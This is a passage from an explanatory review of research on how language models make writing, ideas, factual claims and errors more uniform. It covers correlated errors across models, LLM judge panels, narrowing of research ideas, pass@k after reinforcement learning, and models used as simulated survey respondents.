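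Rewriting by a language model can also make an author's traits harder to detect. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to predict authors' traits from their writing, then tested them on versions that a model had rewritten. For age group, the accuracy score fell from 0.35 to 0.26, close to the 0.24 expected from random guessing. For gender, politics and personality, scores fell from 0.66–0.69 to around 0.6, still well above chance.

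Once the texts had been rewritten, the programs more often classified the author as older, male or a Democrat, regardless of who had written the original. Accuracy may have fallen partly because the programs were trained on unedited text, and programs trained on rewritten text might detect clues that these missed. Losing such clues also has advantages, because employers and governments can use them to track people or discriminate against them.

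### Trends outside the laboratory

Most experiments compare a group in which everyone has AI with one in which nobody does. In real life, only some people use it, which can change the result. In Abdulhai and colleagues' study, heavily AI-written texts formed a cluster separate from the human texts, as did the AI drafts in Jo and Raghavan's study. The first people in a community to use AI may therefore add variety to its writing.

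Suppose two human texts differ by 0.5 on average, two AI-assisted texts by 0.3, and one of each by 0.6. These invented figures give the following averages for the whole group:

| Share of people who use AI | Average difference between two texts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.40 |
| 100% | 0.30 |

In this example, variety rises slightly at first and falls below its original level only when more than half of the group uses AI. A community can therefore look unaffected for some time even if AI makes the texts of the people who use it more alike.

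Sourati and colleagues looked for such changes in about 318,000 Reddit stories, 380,000 local news articles and 80,000 computer science abstracts. The data ran from 2018 to November 2023 for the news articles and to November 2024 for the others. In all three collections, the variance in writing complexity declined after ChatGPT's release. The share of AI-written text in earlier months helped to predict the later variance for Reddit and the abstracts, but not for the news articles.

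These results are much weaker evidence than the rewriting experiment. The abstracts were already becoming more uniform before ChatGPT, although the trend became nearly three times as steep afterwards. On Reddit, the best prediction used AI shares from up to 20 months earlier, but ChatGPT had been available for only 24 months when the data ended. With so many past months and so little data, a model can fit a pattern that is partly accidental. Other changes since 2022, such as who posts on Reddit, could also have contributed.

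College applicants have a strong reason to stand out. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, compared personal statements by 372,793 applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. An earlier version, *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, describes the data as four natural experiments at four American universities. The researchers propose that AI makes the wording more varied but the ideas more alike. This would match the tests on Olmo's stories, in which wording and meaning also moved in opposite directions. An admissions officer who reads for fresh phrasing could then miss that the ideas have become more similar.

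People also made each other's writing more uniform long before AI. Writers copy successful books, newspapers enforce house styles, and the abstracts in Sourati and colleagues' data were becoming more alike before 2022. Padmakumar and He cite an experiment in which word suggestions on phone keyboards led people to write shorter captions with fewer rare words. De Rooij and Biskjaer note that AI's effect resembles what psychologists call fixation, in which seeing an example limits the ideas people have next.

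Human fashions can also reduce variety, so AI is not necessarily the cause of a fall after 2022. AI can still do harm, though, because a few models give similar suggestions to people everywhere at the same time, whereas different teachers, editors and regions spread different fashions.

### Effects that outlast the tool

If AI only affects the text it helps to produce, people can recover their own variety when they stop using it. Padmakumar and He's results are encouraging, since the phrases that people typed themselves remained as varied as before. But De Rooij and Biskjaer found some evidence that the effect persists. In a subset of their studies, people who had used AI went on to do new tasks without it, and their work was still more alike than that of people who had never used it. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because few studies have tested for a lasting effect.

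Models may also influence people who don't use them. According to Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026), researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found that some words ChatGPT uses often are becoming more common in everyday conversation. Morteza Dehghani, who oversaw Sourati and colleagues' study, told Axios that even non-users start to write more like the models because they want their writing to sound influential. If so, experiments that compare users with an unaided group will increasingly understate the models' effect, because people in the unaided group will also have started to write more like the models.

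Laboratory tasks leave out much of what shapes a culture. The main experiments asked for short texts from people who mostly had no readers to win over or reputation to protect. Published writers see which books sell and respond to each other's work. Readers who tire of the same plot may reward writers who avoid it, much as the originality bonus did for the sales pitches. But publishers may prefer work that resembles past successes, which would reinforce the narrowing.

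Shiiku (2025) examined how collective creations evolve in large social-network experiments with both people and AI. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) criticises earlier work for covering only a few fixed combinations of models, tasks and users, and aims to predict how variety changes under other conditions.

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes that most experiments leave a person in charge and use AI as an assistant, but that models can now do much of the work themselves. When they do, the variety of the writing may depend on when a person steps in. Someone who chooses the subject before the model starts could influence the plot more than someone who corrects the sentences at the end, but experiments with human-led writing can't confirm this.

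## Effects on analysis, research and simulated opinion

A narrow range of answers can do more harm in advice than in a story. A manager whose sales are falling may ask three assistants for possible causes and get the same short list each time. The manager never checks the missing causes, and the agreement makes the list look more complete than it is. The assistants may also share a framing, such as treating the fall as a marketing problem, or make the same error.

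Suppose three advisers each answer yes-or-no questions wrongly 20% of the time, and someone follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). If they always make the same errors, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and the second and third advisers add nothing. Shared errors also make unanimous advice less reliable. When three independent advisers all agree, they are right about 98% of the time, but three who share every error always agree and are right only 80% of the time.

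### The range of factual claims

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured how many different claims about the world 27 models make. For each of 155 topics, they sent each model 200 requests for information, such as for an essay. Software split the replies into about 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. The researchers then calculated the effective number of different claims per topic, and did the same for the top 40 Google results.

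The web pages in the search results had an effective number of 3,110 claims per topic, 18.7% more than the 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. Newer versions of most model families made more varied claims than older ones, so the gap has been narrowing. Other studies found that open-ended answers have become more repetitive. Both findings can be true, because a model can organise every essay in the same way and still include more facts than its predecessor.

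Adding passages from web pages to the prompt also made the claims considerably more varied. Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suggest this may be because larger models memorise more of their training text. The study counted false claims along with true ones, so small models may also have seemed more varied because they make more mistakes. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) avoids this problem by considering only valid answers, explanations and lines of reasoning. It still finds that leading models often reduce a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones.

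Few people read forty web pages or send 200 prompts on one topic, so the comparison with search has little bearing on what a single user learns and is more relevant to what a whole population reads. On country-specific topics, the models' claims also reflected the English Wikipedia significantly more than the local-language one for five of eight countries, and the reverse never happened. Prompts in the local language might produce different results.

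### Errors that models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Random choice is a weak baseline, because many questions have one tempting wrong option that people would also tend to choose.

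More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this overlap could come from mistakes in the answer key, because accurate models can agree on a correct answer that the key marks wrong. But the pattern also appeared when Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés suited job descriptions and compared the models' ratings with their own.

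They used these ratings to simulate a job market in which up to 20 firms with the same vacancy each interview their top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of them would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Twenty careful human recruiters would also all reject some of the same applicants, so not all of these rejections are mistakes. But if the models undervalue an applicant for a bad reason, applying to more firms won't help much.

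Developers often use several models as a panel to grade other models' work. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families. The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli converted the average correlation φ between the judges' errors into a number of independent votes:

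effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

With k = 9 judges and a φ of 0.39, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges of this kind could not raise that above 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with about 94% in a simulation of independent judges with the same error rates. The best judge alone scored 71.8%, and it beat the panel on two other sets of items. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right almost always.

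The models called too many pairs contradictory, so they may all have applied a stricter definition of the word than the human raters did. Some of their "errors" would then be differences in definition. But for someone who wants to know how people would judge the sentences, this is still a shared bias that voting can't remove.

An obvious remedy is to consult models from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why this may help less than expected. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

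p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both are wrong 4% + (16% × ρ) of the time. In one of the study's tests, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the rate of shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but cutting each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. Using more accurate models can therefore reduce shared errors more than using more independent ones. In tests on 15 open models, mixing families changed the rate of shared errors by less than a percentage point, and in one of two comparisons it slightly raised the rate.

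Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. For example, a researcher can ask two models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models answer yes to both questions, they have made the same error. The check misses cases where both models consistently get the comparison backwards.

Even in a large collection of models, all of them can fail the same problems. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 cases, but no vote among the models' answers could have solved those problems.

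Chen's results also show that models can differ usefully. On a hard multiple-choice test, the best of 15 models scored 85.0%. Choosing the right model for every question would have raised the score to 97.0%, although lucky guesses inflate that figure. But choosing the right model was difficult. On an easier mix of tests, programs that tried to pick the best model for each question did almost no better than the single best model overall.

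### Research ideas

Researchers increasingly use models to suggest what to study next. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), a language model produced 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were not near-duplicates of earlier ones. The study counted an idea as a duplicate if its cosine similarity to an earlier one exceeded 0.8. Answers with different ideas can also exceed that threshold, as the dispute over *Artificial Hivemind* showed, so the number of distinct ideas may have been higher. Even so, new ideas became steadily rarer as the model generated more.

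Rating ideas one at a time can't reveal how much they resemble each other. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, points out that a thousand ideas may each look new compared with the literature and still follow a handful of templates.

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, looked for such templates. For each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, they identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it. Nine models were given the titles and abstracts of those earlier works and proposed a new study. GPT-5.4 Mini, one of the nine, then sorted the human and AI ideas by the kind of gap they addressed, such as a contradiction, a missing explanation or a lack of evidence.

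Depending on the model, 47% to 64% of the AI ideas aimed to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Synthesis was the main method in 23% to 39% of the AI ideas and 5% of the human ones. Of seven kinds of gap, the human ideas covered an effective number of about 6.1 and the models' ideas about 2.9 to 4.4, calculated from the reported entropies. The individual AI ideas were often good. Claude Sonnet 4.6's proposals were about as specific as the human ones and slightly less generic.

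The test probably encouraged this pattern. The prompt included several papers and an instruction to look for gaps across them, which favors answers that connect the papers. The human authors had no such instruction, and their ideas had also held up in experiments and passed peer review. A fairer comparison would give scientists the same papers and the same prompt.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, analyzed a larger set of 219,655 AI ideas in 12 fields. Their systems could search the literature, and the prompts asked for novelty, in one case for ideas "unlike anything seen before". The average embedding distance between AI ideas in the same research area was 0.554, 7.5% less than the 0.599 between human papers. The distance between ideas from different models was 0.570, so using several models would close only about a third of the gap. The AI ideas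 were narrower than the human papers in every field except mathematics.

The AI ideas also stayed closer to the five papers each system started from than later human papers did. This part of the comparison favours people, because a human paper counted as follow-up work if it cited even one of the five, whatever its main subject. Four of the five models were also fairly small, but GPT-5.4, the only flagship model, produced the narrowest range of ideas.

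Models may suggest more varied ideas when they know more about the user. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) reports a pilot study in which a model that knew something about each person's work gave 24 researchers 22 distinct ideas. Some variety was to be expected because the researchers came from three different areas, and two pairs still received nearly the same suggestion. Training can also help. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) describes a small model whose ideas covered a wider range of research approaches after training that encouraged exploration.

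Published science shows some evidence of narrowing. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Hao and colleagues of 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while AI adoption was associated with a 4.6% smaller range of topics overall. These figures cover AI tools in general, so they don't show that language models' default ideas caused the change. Many AI tools need large datasets, which may have led scientists to move towards topics with plenty of data.

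### Repeated attempts at a problem

A model that can check its answers may try a hard problem many times, but further attempts help only if they differ. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 64%, but if the model makes the same mistake every time, 20 attempts are no better than one.

Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that is less accurate on a single attempt can have a higher pass@k. For example, suppose a varied model solves each of two problems on 10% of attempts, while a narrow model solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

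| Attempts per problem | Varied model, problems solved | Narrow model, problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 5 | 41% | 50% |
| 10 | 65% | 50% |
| 50 | 99% | 50% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

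To check whether lucky guesses explained this result, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model and the trained model each solved 25 of the hardest ones. The base model gave valid reasoning at least once for 24 of its 25, and the trained model for 23. The researchers conclude that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, but can also make it lose others. Learning from a stronger model's examples, by contrast, added new solutions.

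The finding applies to the training methods and the mostly small models of early 2025. It also can't prove that a solution is absent from either model, because a model that fails 128 times might succeed on the next attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position for training on a planned sequence of tasks (a curriculum). Some of the narrowing also comes from the choice of reward and is not inherent in reinforcement learning. DARLING, which rewards both quality and variety, beat ordinary reinforcement learning on competition mathematics, and its lead was larger when the models had many attempts than when they had one.

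When a request has no correct answer, the user can act as the checker by choosing a favourite from several replies. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, study how often users would find at least one of k replies as good as any rival model's single reply. They prove that the best rate anyone can guarantee in general is k/(k + 1), which is 50% for one reply, 80% for four and 90% for nine.

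Common training methods can fall far short of this. If 51% of users prefer answer A and 49% prefer B, a model that learns to always give A satisfies only the majority. Nine copies of A would still lose 49% of users to a rival that gives B, while one A and one B would lose nobody. Picking at random from all possible replies would not solve the problem either, because the model would need an enormous number of attempts to include the good ones. Cai and Zheng describe a training objective that would reach the best rate, but their result is theoretical.

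### Original results from models with narrow defaults

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

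Yet AI has also solved famous open problems in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved within six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. Among the top 300 problems, a fifth of AI results were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of human results from the past decade. A much larger share might have suggested that the AI results came from searching through many cases.

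These findings are compatible because a default is what a model usually does, while solving an open problem takes only one success. If a model tries the right approach in one of every 10,000 attempts on average, it has a 99% chance of trying it at least once in 50,000 attempts. Nobody could read 50,000 attempted proofs, but a program may be able to check them. Bisht and colleagues point out that software can verify a formal mathematical proof, or show where it fails, within seconds. Testing a new material can take months, and somebody then has to interpret the result.

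Epoch AI's tasks had no such check, and its staff graded the work by hand. A model can judge its own attempts, but if it rates its usual answer above a better one, more attempts won't help. Using another model as the judge has a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrated less accurate models, because the judges marked wrong answers correct when they would have made the same mistake.

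Search is also limited because, as Bisht and colleagues argue, AI systems that criticise and rank their own ideas only reorder what the model has already produced. If training has made a good idea extremely unlikely, better ranking won't make the model produce it.

A model's usual approach may also be one that people rarely use. In Parikh's census, the models' favourite answers often differed from the students'. If the same is true of methods, every model could first try an approach that mathematicians have rarely tried, and the models would add to the range of human ideas even while agreeing with one another. That would fit the finding that AI ideas in mathematics were not narrower than those in human papers, but that finding rests on embedding distances, which are weak evidence about proof methods.

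A count of solved problems doesn't show how many attempts failed, how much people guided the work, or whether models with more varied habits would have solved more. Researchers could test the last of these by giving two versions of a model the same checker and number of attempts, and changing only how varied the attempts are.

### Simulated respondents

Social scientists and companies sometimes use models in place of people in surveys and experiments. A model's correct answer can misrepresent those people if they would have answered incorrectly.

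Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested models on records of hundreds of psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants. In one experiment, people had to decide whether strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" were English words. The researchers gave each model the record of a participant's session and measured the probability it assigned to that person's actual responses.

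Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. On average, the difference was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. These effects are small, but in Alibaba's Qwen family they grew from 0.02 in Qwen 2 to 0.16 in Qwen 3.5. The base models also became better at predicting people over successive generations.

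Post-training must have changed some of the model's most likely responses, not just reduced the spread, because the model became less accurate at predicting people's choices. If post-training had only made the existing top responses more likely, accuracy would have stayed the same or risen. The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up human biases from text and that training for correct reasoning then removes them. Removing these biases is useful in an assistant but not in a model meant to simulate people.

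Telling the models a participant's age, gender, nationality and other details barely improved the predictions. Such details may be of little use for predicting which key a particular person will press, but they didn't help in studies of child development either, where age does affect behaviour. Earlier work found that personas can make a simulated population more realistic, which can be true even if they barely help predict what individuals do.

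Different models can also give different estimates for the same population. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) described a traveller to nine open models and asked for the probability that the traveller's destination was each of 300 American airports. Asking for probabilities avoids relying on models to sample from a distribution, which they often can't do even when they can describe it. Each model's top choices soon settled when the researchers repeated the question. But different sizes of Llama gave the same five most likely airports in fewer than 13% of cases, and the choice of model changed the results more than the wording of the prompt did.

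Five identical picks out of 300 is a strict test, but measures of the whole distribution also showed large differences. Models' agreement on questions such as "Name a tree" therefore doesn't extend to every kind of choice. The study did not compare the answers with real travel data, so the models' stable preferences may all be wrong. A company that consults only one model could easily mistake consistent answers for accurate ones.

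### Fine-tuning on real answers

Imitation narrows a model's range of outputs when the examples come from one or two teachers, but can widen it when they come from many people. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned the four small models that they had compared with survey respondents, using individual answers to the same three surveys. Three of the models were too repetitive before fine-tuning, but with more than about 3,000 examples, the typical rate of matching answers was within 10% of the human level for every model and survey.

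Too few examples could make matters worse. One model that had started close to the human level became more than twice as repetitive as people on one survey before it recovered. Training on human programs also moved all four models towards the human level of variety, including two that had varied too much. The researchers prove that this must happen if training brings a model close enough to the real distribution. In their notation, p is the distribution of people's answers, q is the model's, and C is the chance that two random answers match:

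|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

As the KL divergence approaches zero, the model's spread must approach the human one. The reverse isn't true, because a model can have exactly the right spread and still favour the wrong answers. The bound is also loose. If people split 60/40 between two possible answers, their C is 0.52. At a KL divergence of 0.01, the bound guarantees only that the model's C is within 0.1 of that, but it would actually lie between about 0.50 and 0.56.

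Such training can carry over to other questions. When Jo fine-tuned a small Llama model on opinions about one topic, its answers moved closer to the public's on nearly every other topic too. The gains were largest on related topics, such as trust in institutions after training on politics or the Covid pandemic. Binz and colleagues found broader transfer in Centaur, a model some of them had fine-tuned on psychology experiments. Even in experiments unlike those in its training data, Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than its starting model did, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations.

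The side effects are harder to predict. Training on opinion surveys lowered the small Llama model's scores on general knowledge questions, while training on *Family Feud* answers raised them. The *Family Feud* version told a wider range of jokes but consistently left out the punchline, and it cut off about a third of its stories. Jo tested only one model, with a billion parameters, and a larger one might keep more of its other abilities. For now, it seems safer to train a separate model for simulating people than to retrain an assistant that is also used for other tasks.
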